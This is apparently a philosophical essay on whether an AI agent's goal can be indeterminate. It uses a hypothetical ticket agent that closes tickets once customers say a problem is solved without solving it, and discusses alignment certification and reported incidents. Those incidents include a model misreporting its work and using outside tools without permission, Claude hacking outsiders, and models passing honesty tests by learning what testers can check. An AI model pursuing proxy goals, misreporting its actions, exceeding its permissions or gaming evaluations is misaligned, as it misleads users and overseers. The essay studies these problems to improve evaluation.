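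Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the goal and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description is about as long as before. Suppose an agent's behaviour fits A1 combined with a competent planner. Then it also fits a desire for problems to stay *unsolved* combined with a planner that always picks whatever serves its goal worst. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer either description, although any engineer would readily choose the first.

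Simplicity also depends on the language we write the programs in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest. The length of a description is a matter of fact only after we choose a language. Philosophers who follow Lewis may reply that some properties are objectively more natural than others. But whether being solved is more natural than being solved-until-January would be a fact about those two properties, not about the agent.

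### How much rationality to assume

Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and looked for the weakest assumption that avoids it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two. One was that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the reversed pair. The other was that we already know what the person wants in some tasks, so we can learn the planner there and use it to infer goals elsewhere.

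They tested both on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness, using a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning how an agent planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was itself an inaccurate planner, and the harm from this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, we will need to combine learning with what we already know about human biases.

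*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) points out that escaping the impossibility result requires some standard of good decision-making, but that the standard can be weaker than perfect optimality. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that people are rational can give worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behaviour altogether, but an accurate model of their mistakes reveals *more* about what they want. For example, suppose engineers know that an agent overlooks the last line of long payment logs. If it closes tickets only when the failed refund appears on that line, its closures are evidence for A1.

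So the theorem stands, and what we have learned since is that fairly modest assumptions can get around it, if they are correct.

A minimal assumption of rationality is part of what "goal" means, so it is neither a discovery about the agent nor an arbitrary choice by the interpreter. Something that reliably steers away from an outcome doesn't have that outcome as its goal, and this is enough to exclude the reversed pair. But the assumption doesn't determine how many mistakes the agent can make before A1 stops being its goal.

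Engineers can answer part of this question by measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that first tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best its abilities allow. If version two of the ticket agent can always tell from a payment log that a refund has failed, misreading the log doesn't explain its 48 closures. But the method assumes that the system was trying during the ability tests, which is itself a modest claim about its goals.

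### What the insides and the training add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how looking inside an agent could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob, have inferred from his confidence that she will lose, and be calling so that he can enjoy a big win. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

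If we found that her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, we could conclude that she wants to win. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is *below* one half, she wants Bob to win. But these conclusions hold only if we are right that a certain part of the procedure represents her chance of winning.

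*Learning human preferences*, a later post on the same problem, describes a program whose modules and connections we can see, but without their names. If "beliefs" and "preferences" occupy similar places in the diagram, we can swap the labels and the diagram will still be correct. We could also reduce both to wires and call everything else "action selection". Further assumptions can help us choose between labels, such as the assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Researchers could check how fast each module changes, but the assumption comes from our idea of a preference.

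Attempts to match networks with algorithms face a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a network can be matched with any algorithm that has the same outputs if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Engineers could then "find" an algorithm in version two that pursues A1 and slips 48 times, or one that pursues A2 and slips 52 times. Sutter and colleagues even got near-perfect matches from language models whose weights were still random.

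Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which are much simpler. But there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. They also found that as training went on, simpler translations were enough. This suggests that a translation's simplicity reflects a real property of the network, even if nobody can say exactly how simple a translation must be to count.

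Strict limits may still leave many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each part as a set of logic gates. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. These explanations differ about the steps of a calculation, not about a goal, and networks trained on several tasks had fewer of them. Large models may be less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues think someone would have to show why.

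Training history is also a matter of fact, but it can't settle which goal attributions count unless we also appeal to naturalness. Bergman notes that every fly a frog's ancestors caught was also an "insect before time *t* or BB pellet after *t*", so evolutionary history alone fits that content as well as it fits "insect". Likewise, every ticket that earned the agent a reward was a case of "solved this year or thanked next year". Bergman thinks that theorists may require natural resemblances and leave it to others to explain what makes a resemblance natural. That seems fair, since we rely on the distinction between natural and unnatural resemblances whenever we generalise from past cases.

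### When a constraint contains the answer

So we need constraints, but a badly chosen one can guarantee the result. Philosophers often recommend a principle of charity, which tells us to interpret others as mostly reasonable. We can easily mistake charity towards the developers for charity towards the agent. Suppose the company prefers, other things being equal, attributions that match what the training was meant to achieve. Then A1 ranks above A2 for version two, and "it is aligned" becomes supertrue because the company assumed it.

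The second assumption Shah and colleagues tried could have the same effect. It requires knowing the goal in some tasks, which is reasonable for simulated agents whose rewards they wrote themselves. If the company assumed that its agent had A1 on the 10,000 ordinary tickets, it would learn a planner that suits A1 and would then probably read any closure of a failed-refund ticket as a mistake.

Critics can make the opposite error by insisting that a hidden goal is admissible no matter what the agent would do. No system could then count as aligned.

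Version one is a good test for a proposed constraint. It would close all 100 split tickets, and if any agent has goal A2, this one does. If a constraint lets the company explain away those closures too, by saying that the agent wants to solve problems but trusts customers too much, the company could use it to excuse almost any behaviour. Fixing the constraints before seeing the results helps but isn't enough, because a company can easily guess in advance which constraints will favour it.

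### How close is close enough?

Suppose the company settles on fair constraints and runs 1,000 tests on version two. In 900 of them, the agent does what A1 and A2 both recommend. The other 100 are the split tickets. Overall, A1 fits 952 tests and A2 fits 948. A3 fits only 880, partly because the tests include tickets like the faulty router, where the agent arranges a lasting repair and A3 recommends the six-week patch.

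The company now needs to choose a margin. If it admits attributions within 0.3 percentage points of the best, only A1 remains and "it is aligned" is supertrue. If it widens the margin to 1 point, which admits A2, or to 10 points, which admits all three, the sentence is neither true nor false, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The company could also change the result by adding easy tests. A1 leads A2 by four tickets out of 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. If the company adds 334 ordinary tickets that fit both, the lead falls just below 0.3 points, and A2 becomes admissible under the narrowest margin too.

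A better method is to compare two attributions only on cases where they disagree. For version two, A1 fits 52% of these cases and A2 fits 48%, however many easy tickets the company includes. For version one, the figures are 0% and 100%. With any margin from 4 to 99 points, A2 is version one's goal and version two is tied. Margins near either end of that range would be unreasonable for other agents, but many in between would be reasonable. Choosing the exact margin is still a decision about how to use the word "goal", but it hardly affects these two verdicts.

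### Should a mixed goal be on the list?

The company also has to decide which attributions to compare. One candidate is the either-or goal, under which the agent wants the problem to be solved *or* the customer to say it is. Both actions are equally good under this goal on every split ticket. If an attribution "fits" whenever no other action would be better under the attributed goal, the either-or goal fits all 1,000 cases. A1 is then 4.8 points behind the best attribution, and A2 is 5.2 points behind.

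| Margin | "It is aligned", comparing A1, A2 and A3 | "It is aligned", with the either-or goal added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Supertrue (only A1 remains) | Superfalse (only the either-or goal remains) |
| 1 point | Neither (A1 and A2 remain) | Superfalse (only the either-or goal remains) |
| 10 points | Neither (all three remain) | Neither (the either-or goal, A1 and A2 remain) |

With the narrowest margin, adding one candidate changes the verdict from the best possible to the worst. This is partly a fault in the scoring, which favours goals that forbid very little. A goal of doing anything at all would also score 100%. A fairer method would give an attribution less credit when it allows more actions.

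The either-or goal is still worth considering because, unlike A1 and A2, it explains why the agent is reliable on ordinary tickets and erratic on split ones. If version two closes every split ticket once closing is slightly better under both A1 and A2, the company should count the either-or goal and drop A1 and A2, and the agent is then definitely not aligned with the intended goal. If the division stays near 48–52, the company should leave the either-or goal out.

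A bare list of the agent's 1,000 actions would also fit perfectly. Excluding it requires a judgement about what counts as an explanation, though almost everybody shares that judgement.

### When the list itself is unsettled

Suppose ordinary usage of "goal" allows a margin of either 0.3 points or 1 point on the 1,000 tests. Usage then doesn't settle which attributions are admissible. Philosophers call this higher-order indeterminacy.

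"It is determinately aligned" is true if the margin is 0.3 and false if it is 1, so it has no settled truth value either, and neither a developer nor a critic can properly assert or deny it. We could ask whether the agent is *determinately* determinately aligned, meaning that "it is aligned" is supertrue under every acceptable margin. It isn't, because the margin of 1 point is acceptable. A cautious company could therefore require a claim to be true on the widest acceptable list. But it may be vague which margins are acceptable, and then the same problem arises again.

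Williamson and others object that supervaluation replaces one sharp boundary with another. It doesn't need an exact number of hairs below which someone is bald, but it seems to need an exact set of acceptable definitions of "bald". Supervaluationists such as Keefe reply that "acceptable" is vague too. This reply is consistent, but it means a table of supertrue and superfalse sentences is more precise than the facts it describes.

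Bergman argues that, on some theories of content, there can be no second level. Suppose a state's contents are all those whose conditions it meets. To have both the set {P, Q} and the set {Q, R}, the state would have to meet the conditions for P, Q and R, so it would have the single set {P, Q, R}.

That works if the state definitely meets each condition or definitely doesn't. But a goal has to explain the agent's behaviour about as well as the best alternative does, and "about as well" is vague. Bergman describes a similar source of vagueness in Ruth Millikan's account of words like "tall", which says the word applies to anyone usefully close to a paradigm of tallness. "Usefully close" has no exact limit. Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon from having several contents. Version two may well involve both, since A1 and A2 each explain part of its behaviour, and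 it is vague how much of that behaviour an attribution has to explain, and how well.

Higher-order indeterminacy matters most for agents near a boundary. An agent that would keep working on 99 of the 100 split tickets has A1 rather than A2 under any sensible margin. The hard cases are somewhere between that agent and version two. For those, the company should report the split instead of trying to settle how many times to repeat "determinately".

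### Lists for an unknown goal

The company can also list possible goals for version one before it stages any split tickets, but this list describes the company's evidence, not the agent. If the entries differ on whether the agent is aligned, that shows only that the company doesn't know yet.

The thank-you hypothesis belongs on this list because nobody has yet observed the dispositions that would exclude it. The company can still use simplicity and training history to give it a low probability. If training tends to produce simpler goals, the simplicity of A1 is evidence that the agent has that goal, not merely a reason to prefer describing the agent that way.

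The margin also has a different purpose, which is to allow for chance in the test results. If the 100 split tickets were a random sample from a much larger set, A1's lead of four could easily be luck. The company should keep A2 on the list until it has run more tests. It should generally use a wider margin than it would for an unfixed goal, since leaving out the true goal would make its conclusions unreliable.

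*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how such a list can be used without probabilities. It works out which actions an AI system might take given uncertainty about the system's model of the world, including in environments where nobody has observed the system. The company could do the same with uncertainty about the agent's goals. On an ordinary ticket, A1, A2 and A3 all lead to a repair, so the company can predict a repair. On a failed refund, it can predict only that the agent will either resend the money or close the ticket.

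New evidence should shorten the list, but how fast depends on the planner. Suppose the company stages five failed refunds and version one closes all five tickets. If an agent with A1 errs 5% of the time, the chance of five errors in a row is about 3 in 10 million, so A1 seems ruled out. But an agent with A1 that trusted customers more than payment logs would also have closed all five. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a behaviour given a goal is undefined until we say how likely each planner is. The company could test for misplaced trust by asking the agent, in a separate task with no ticket to close, whether each of the five customers received their money. If it correctly answers that none of them did, misplaced trust becomes a much less plausible explanation for the closures.

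## Can supervaluation serve as a test of alignment?

A company with a list of admissible attributions could certify a model as aligned only if "it is aligned" is supertrue. Both versions of the ticket agent fail this test on the intended-goal reading. Version one definitely has A2 (the customer says the problem is solved), and version two is tied between A2 and the intended A1 (the problem is solved). A third agent might keep working on all 100 failed refunds and arrange the permanent repair for every faulty router. Those choices rule out A2 and A3 (the ticket stays closed for 30 days), so this agent passes if A1, A2 and A3 were the only candidates.

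The rule turns out to be more useful for checking specific claims about a model than for certifying it as aligned.

### Applying the rule

Once evaluators have listed the attributions that the facts don't rule out, they can easily check whether "it is aligned" is false on any of them. Making the list is most of the work, because many of the relevant facts are about what the agent would do in situations nobody has tested.

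Evaluators therefore have to start with a longer list of every attribution that their evidence hasn't excluded. If this list includes all the admissible attributions, a sentence that is true on every entry is supertrue, so evaluators can sometimes certify an agent before they finish shortening the list. A refusal to certify is less informative. Before the company stages any failed refunds or router tickets, version one and the third agent have the same list, and both fail the test. The company should report this result as "not shown to be aligned".

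It is also hard to be sure the longer list is complete, because evaluators can list only the goals they think of. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators settled on a different motive from the one OpenAI first suggested.

### Would any model pass?

A chess program with a hand-written objective of winning would pass easily, but trained models will often fail over small details. Suppose the company intends customers to get their money back, and nothing about its agent settles whether a store credit also counts as solving the problem. One admissible attribution then matches the company's intention and another doesn't, so the agent fails. Since goals are probably indeterminate in their finer details, almost any trained model would fail if the intention were detailed enough.

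The acceptable-goal reading helps because it lets the company certify an agent if every admissible attribution is a goal the company could accept, and it might accept both money and store credit. A2 is still unacceptable, so the test isn't lax. The company could also limit the certificate to a stated range of work, such as billing tickets under $500. It is an open question whether any current language model would pass even this version.

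### Agents that fail in the same way

Suppose one agent is tied between A1 and A2, and another is tied between A1 and a goal of copying customers' card numbers. "It is aligned" is neither true nor false of either agent. Almost any company would prefer the first agent, but the rule gives both the same result, so turning the second agent into the first would not count as an improvement. Counting the attributions on which each agent is aligned wouldn't help, since anyone can change the count by splitting one attribution into two.

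Evaluators can detect some of the difference by testing more sentences. "It does not aim to copy card numbers" is supertrue of the first agent and unsettled for the second. If every reassuring sentence that is supertrue of one agent is also supertrue of another, the second agent is at least as good. Often, though, each agent will do better than the other on some sentences. Comparing an agent that might flatter customers with one that might overcharge them requires judging how bad flattery and overcharging are, and supervaluation offers no way to do that.

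### Passing by shortening the list

A supertrue sentence stays supertrue when an attribution is removed from the list of attributions. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has a reason to argue for the shortest possible list, and can do so because it is vague how closely an attribution must fit.

If the list of admissible attributions is empty, any agent passes the test, because logicians count "every attribution on the list makes this sentence true" as true when the list has no entries. An agent so erratic that no goal explained its behaviour would pass as aligned, even though "it is not aligned" would also be supertrue. The rule must therefore also require that at least one attribution is admissible.

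Giving the list to an independent evaluator would prevent the most obvious abuse. The developer could then get an entry removed only by citing a fact about the agent, such as how it handled split tickets chosen by the evaluator. The evaluator would need to keep those tickets secret, because a developer who knew about them could train the agent to handle them well. The agent might then resend every refund in the test but still close tickets in cases that look slightly different.

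### Treating a gap as a failure

Version two should fail the test, even though "it is not aligned" isn't supertrue either. A certificate of alignment is supposed to let people use the intended goal to predict what an agent will do in new situations. They can't do that if an equally good explanation of the agent leads to a different prediction.

The case for counting a truth-value gap as a failed test depends on the stakes. If a hospital rejects a drug-ordering agent that would have worked well, its staff keep ordering drugs themselves. If it accepts an agent that aims to make the chart look right rather than to get the patient the right drug, patients could die. When wrongly accepting an agent is so much worse than wrongly rejecting one, it makes sense to require the developer to establish that the agent is aligned, and a truth-value gap means the developer hasn't. The argument is much weaker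 for an agent that recommends music.

The policy has drawbacks if nearly every model falls in the gap. A certificate that no model can get doesn't help buyers choose between models. A regulator who banned every uncertified model would lose the benefits of the harmless ones, and developers would have little reason to remove one dangerous possibility while others remained. There would also be strong pressure to shorten the list until some model passed. It would be better to ask whether a particular *way of using* the model is safe enough on every admissible attribution.

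### Minimising the worst loss

Researchers in reward learning, which tries to infer a reward function from data such as demonstrations or comparisons, have a method that does something similar. The data usually leave a feasible set of reward functions. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods choose an arbitrary member of this set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

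x\* = arg minₓ max_{r ∈ R} L(r, x)

Here R is the feasible set, x is an option, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. For each option, we find the reward function in R that makes it look worst. We then choose the option that looks least bad by this standard. Its worst-case loss is

I = minₓ max_{r ∈ R} L(r, x)

Lazzati and Metelli call I the "uninformativeness" of the data for the decision at hand. If I is zero, some option has zero loss whichever reward function is correct, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for this decision. If I is large, even the best option might turn out badly, and they recommend collecting more data or accepting a weaker guarantee. The same data can be informative enough for one decision and not for another. They use the worst case rather than an average because they have no probabilities for the members of the feasible set.

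Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more one policy is worth than another according to someone's unknown reward function. Each reward function in the feasible set gives a value for this difference. The algorithm searches for the smallest value, m, and the largest, M, by repeatedly adjusting a candidate reward function and penalising it for contradicting the data. It then returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. With limited data, the algorithm can only estimate m and M, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds I by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires at least one reward function that satisfies all the constraints from the data with some slack.

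They illustrate the algorithm with a simulated person, Alice, and a three-lane road on which there are balls, squares and triangles. Alice values passing over balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback about Alice's preferences, the feasible set allowed anything from about −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.2, which was wrong by 0.19 and could have been wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the feasible set could have been wrong by about 1.64.

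The range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show that Alice prefers steering right. Someone who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would probably conclude that she does. A test that required the claim to be true for every member of the feasible set would be inconclusive, so the two methods work best together. The experiment is a small proof of concept, and Rob-ReL handles only some reward-learning problems.

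The safest compromise when choosing a reward function may lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive, since researchers have concentrated on recovering a reward function from inside the set. A company could sensibly plan around such a compromise but shouldn't report it as the agent's goal, because the evidence has ruled it out.

### A decision about the ticket agent

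Suppose A1, A2 and A3 are all admissible for a ticket agent. The company can deploy the agent freely, have a person check the payment log and the repair before each ticket closes, or withhold the agent and use human staff. The table gives the monthly loss from each option in thousands of dollars.

| Option | A1: problem solved | A2: customer says so | A3: stays closed | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
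| Deploy freely | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Deploy with human checks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Free deployment is best on A1, but it could lead to a loss of 9. Checked deployment has the smallest worst-case loss, 3, which is also the uninformativeness of the company's evidence for this decision.

"Checked deployment loses at most 4" is true in all three columns, so it is supertrue. "The agent is aligned" is true only under A1. If the company can afford to lose $4,000 a month, it can use the agent with checks without deciding what the agent wants. The company also has a reason to make partial improvements, because retraining that reduced the damage under A3 would lower the worst loss from free deployment, even if the agent still couldn't get a certificate.

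The choice is also harder to manipulate than the certificate. If the company drops A3 from the list, the worst losses become 6 for free deployment, 2 for checked deployment and 5 for withholding, so checked deployment is still the best choice. Free deployment becomes the best choice only if the company drops both A2 and A3. Adding attributions can have a larger effect. If a critic adds the goal of copying card numbers, with losses of 40, 12 and 5, the company should withhold the agent. The decision then depends on whether that goal is admissible, so the two sides can argue about that and ignore attributions that wouldn't change the decision.

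Looking only at the worst case can be too cautious when the goal is merely unknown. If the company had good grounds to be 99% sure of A1, free deployment would lose at most $90 a month on average, compared with about $2,000 for checked deployment.

### What if no reward function is the true one?

Lazzati and Metelli assume that a true reward function, r\*, exists and belongs to the feasible set. Their guarantee follows because the loss under r\* can't exceed the largest loss under any member of the set.

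If nothing settled which of the remaining reward functions was Alice's, there would be no r\* for the guarantee to apply to. The figure of 0.82 would still be the greatest distance between the algorithm's estimate and any of the equally good answers, but it would no longer limit the distance from a correct one. The calculation for the ticket agent would still work, because it doesn't depend on picking one column as correct. "Checked deployment loses at most 3" is supertrue, but "checked deployment loses exactly 2" is neither true nor false.

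But the company's losses depend on what the agent does, whichever goal we attribute to it. Version two is tied between A1 and A2 and acts as A2 recommends on 48% of the split tickets. If each of those closures costs about the same, free deployment would lose the company about 0.48 × $6,000, or $2,900 a month. This average is between the losses for A1 and A2.

An agent that mixes two goals can also do worse than it would under either one alone. Suppose moving a customer to a new billing system requires closing the old account and opening a new one. One goal recommends both steps and the other recommends neither. An agent that closes the old account and then stops leaves the customer with no service, a loss that doesn't appear in either goal's column. So if an agent's goal is unfixed, the worst figure in the table is a reliable limit only if the table allows for such erratic combinations. Evaluators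 who know the agent's dispositions can avoid this problem by working out the losses directly from them.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

AI companies and their reviewers already make judgements that resemble certificates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

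The argument combines claims about the models' capabilities, their tendencies, and safeguards that would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. The capability claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". One claim about tendencies is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests.

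METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

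METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on the models' limited capability, and that argument doesn't require knowing their goals. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe whatever it wanted, "it will not cause a catastrophe" is true on every attribution of goals, including the worst ones. This is the same kind of reassurance as the limit on losses from checked deployment, and it lasts only until the models become more capable, which may be soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

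The supervaluational standard would not have changed METR's overall conclusion, and the reviewers had already separated low risk from alignment. It might have improved Anthropic's claim that unknown misalignment is very unlikely. A probability of misalignment makes sense if "misalignment" means a disposition to do harmful things, because a model usually either has such a disposition or lacks it. If the word refers to the model's goal, it may also be indeterminate whether that goal is harmful. An auditor using supervaluation would ask for a separate estimate of how likely this indeterminacy is, because an estimate that covers only definite misalignment could be very low for a model like version two.

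Anthropic made a more direct claim about goals in a letter to the US Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders. It wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted by Nathan Calvin in a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

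The letter draws a false contrast. A misconfigured system can put a model in a situation its developers never planned for, and such situations are often split cases. The model may have had the intended goal and misunderstood where it was, or it may have cared about finishing the task and not about whom it harmed. Both explanations are compatible with a misconfiguration. Anthropic would have needed to show that the incidents were just as likely under the first explanation as under the second before saying that they were no evidence of misaligned goals.

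### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a lack of ability wasn't the problem.

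Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff explains alignment as how well a model adheres to what people would like it to do, which is close to the acceptable-conduct reading.

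OpenAI's verdict was therefore about behaviour, although the company called the first problem "deception", which suggests a motive. A model might misreport its work because it wants to mislead users, because it wants to seem successful, or because it keeps poor track of its own actions. On all three explanations, users can't rely on the model's reports, which is reason enough not to release it. The claim that the model tries to mislead users is true on the first explanation, arguably true on the second, and false on the third. Supervaluation would have supported OpenAI's decision without settling the model's motive.

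OpenAI's tests also compared the model with its predecessor, which the certification rule can't do. A rule that failed both models would have given the company no reason to prefer the older one.

OpenAI has other pass-or-fail checks. It says GPT-6 Astra was subject to a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before the company used it internally. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds, among other changes. A developer can lower the thresholds it sets, so these checks have the same weakness as a list of attributions that the developer writes.

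The supervaluational standard would have mattered more if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed. A model could do well on a test of honesty because it cares about its users, or because it has learned which of its actions testers can verify. Before certifying Astra as aligned, OpenAI would have had to distinguish between these explanations, for example by giving it tasks in which nobody seemed able to check whether it had exceeded its authority.

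## Should we act differently when the goal is unfixed rather than unknown?

If a company doesn't know its agent's goal, it can estimate how likely each candidate is and run tests to improve its estimates. If the goal is unfixed, there may be no right answer for those estimates to approach, so it is less clear what the company should believe or do. Philosophers disagree about both. But most of the company's decisions depend more on how the agent would behave than on which philosopher is right.

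### How confident should we be in an unsettled claim?

Philosophers measure confidence with *credences*, numbers from 0 to 1. If the agent's goal is fixed but unknown, someone with a credence of 0.7 that the agent is aligned should have a credence of 0.3 that it isn't.

Hartry Field argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that the two numbers can add up to less than 1 if the claim may be indeterminate. Someone who is certain that nothing settles whether the agent is aligned should have a credence of 0 in "it is aligned" and also in "it is not aligned". Their credence in "it is aligned or it is not aligned" should still be 1, so Field keeps ordinary logic but gives up the ordinary laws of probability. In general, a person's credence in a claim, Q(A), should be the probability that the claim is determinately true:

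Q(A) = P(determinately A)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is determinately aligned, a 20% chance that it is determinately not aligned, and a 50% chance that nothing settles whether it is aligned. On Field's view, the company's credence should be 0.3 in "it is aligned" and 0.2 in "it is not aligned". The remaining 0.5 is its confidence that the question has no settled answer.

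Field wants to explain how treating a question as unsettled differs from treating it as unanswerable. Most people assume that the inside of a black hole has certain details, even if we may never know them. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Field thinks supervaluation doesn't explain the difference by itself, because it defines "determinately" using admissible interpretations, and we need to know what is determinate before we can say which interpretations are admissible. Field instead explains "determinately" by its role in our thinking. People who regard a question as unsettled don't divide their confidence between the answers, because they think it would be misguided even to guess.

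### Objections to very low credences

Santorio and Williams call this view "rejectionism" and, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* (2022), object that it is absurd as advice about the future. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* describes a standard reading of Aristotle on which a claim about an open future event is not yet true or false. Someone who accepted this and followed Field could not be certain that they will catch this afternoon's train, or that they won't. That is fine, but they would also have to reject both claims completely, which would make it impossible to plan.

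However, they also show that rejectionism is hard to avoid. They start from the principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should be certain that it is determinately true. It would be odd to bet at any odds that the agent is aligned while suspecting that nothing settles whether it is. The argument then runs:

1. If the company learned for certain that the agent is aligned, it should become certain that the agent is determinately aligned.
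2. So, given that the agent is aligned, the probability that it is determinately aligned is 1.
3. So "it is determinately aligned" is at least as probable as "it is aligned".
4. If the company is certain that nothing settles the matter, "it is determinately aligned" has probability 0, and therefore so does "it is aligned".

Santorio and Williams don't accept the conclusion in every case. They suggest that the usual rules for updating beliefs may need revising for words like "determinately". The learning in step 1 also looks doubtful for an unfixed goal, because the company couldn't learn from any evidence that the agent is aligned if nothing makes it aligned. Santorio and Williams reply that this objection would block the argument only for claims that nobody could rationally learn.

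*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) raises a different objection, against theories that answer paradoxes by changing classical logic. A perfectly self-aware reasoner considers the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true". If she believes it, it is false. If she doesn't believe it, it is true, and she can work this out, so she ought to believe it. One response is to say that it is indeterminate whether she believes it. But then the sentence is also indeterminate, and a rejectionist would tell her to reject it. If she does, she definitely doesn't believe it, which makes it true, so again she ought to believe it.

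Caie concludes that if it is indeterminate whether the agent is aligned, it should also be indeterminate whether we believe that it is. In the example with chances of 30%, 20% and 50%, the company's credence in "it is aligned" would definitely be at least 0.3 and at most 0.8, but it would be indeterminate whether it was 0.3 and whether it was 0.8. Caie admits that this gives up an advantage of Field's view, because we can no longer use people's attitudes to explain what "indeterminate" means. It is also hard to see how a company could follow this advice on purpose.

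### Choosing when the attributions disagree

Another approach represents a person's opinion by a set of credences, one for each admissible way of settling the question. In the same example, the company's credence that the agent is aligned is 0.8 if we count the unsettled cases as aligned and 0.3 if we don't, so the set contains only those two numbers.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) uses such sets to work out how someone should act. In its example, Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine. A person called Omega will come out, and nothing will settle whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha gives up the money he would have spent on a last party.

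| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, there is no probability to use in the calculation. Williams considers a rule that permits any action that is best on at least one way of settling whether Alpha survives, so he may invest or refuse. Under a further rule, he chooses at random, and the probability of each choice equals the share of admissible interpretations on which it is best.

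Williams takes this seriously because the alternatives seem to settle implicitly whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha would be treating Omega as somebody else if he refused every offer, however large, and as himself if he accepted every one. Alpha could instead invest only when the prize was large enough, but Williams thinks that policy belongs with theories on which truth comes in degrees. He doesn't claim to have proved that Alpha should choose at random, and he doubts that every kind of indeterminacy calls for the same response.

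Now suppose the company gains 10 by deploying an aligned agent, loses 40 by deploying a misaligned one, and gets 0 by withholding it. The agent is tied between the intended goal, A1 (the problem is solved), and A2 (the customer says it is solved). Deploying is best on A1 and withholding is best on A2, so Williams's rules would allow either and have the company choose at random. If A1 and A2 counted equally, the company would have a 50% chance of deploying. The chance would still be 50% if the loss on A2 rose from 40 to 40 million, so this is a bad way to decide whether to release an AI system.

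Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, applies supervaluation to the choice itself. An action is determinately permissible if every credence function in the set permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. Both deploying and withholding the tied agent fall into this third category. Rinard thinks it is a mistake to expect a theory to classify every action as permissible or impermissible. That may be right, but the company still has to choose, and neither option is determinately permissible.

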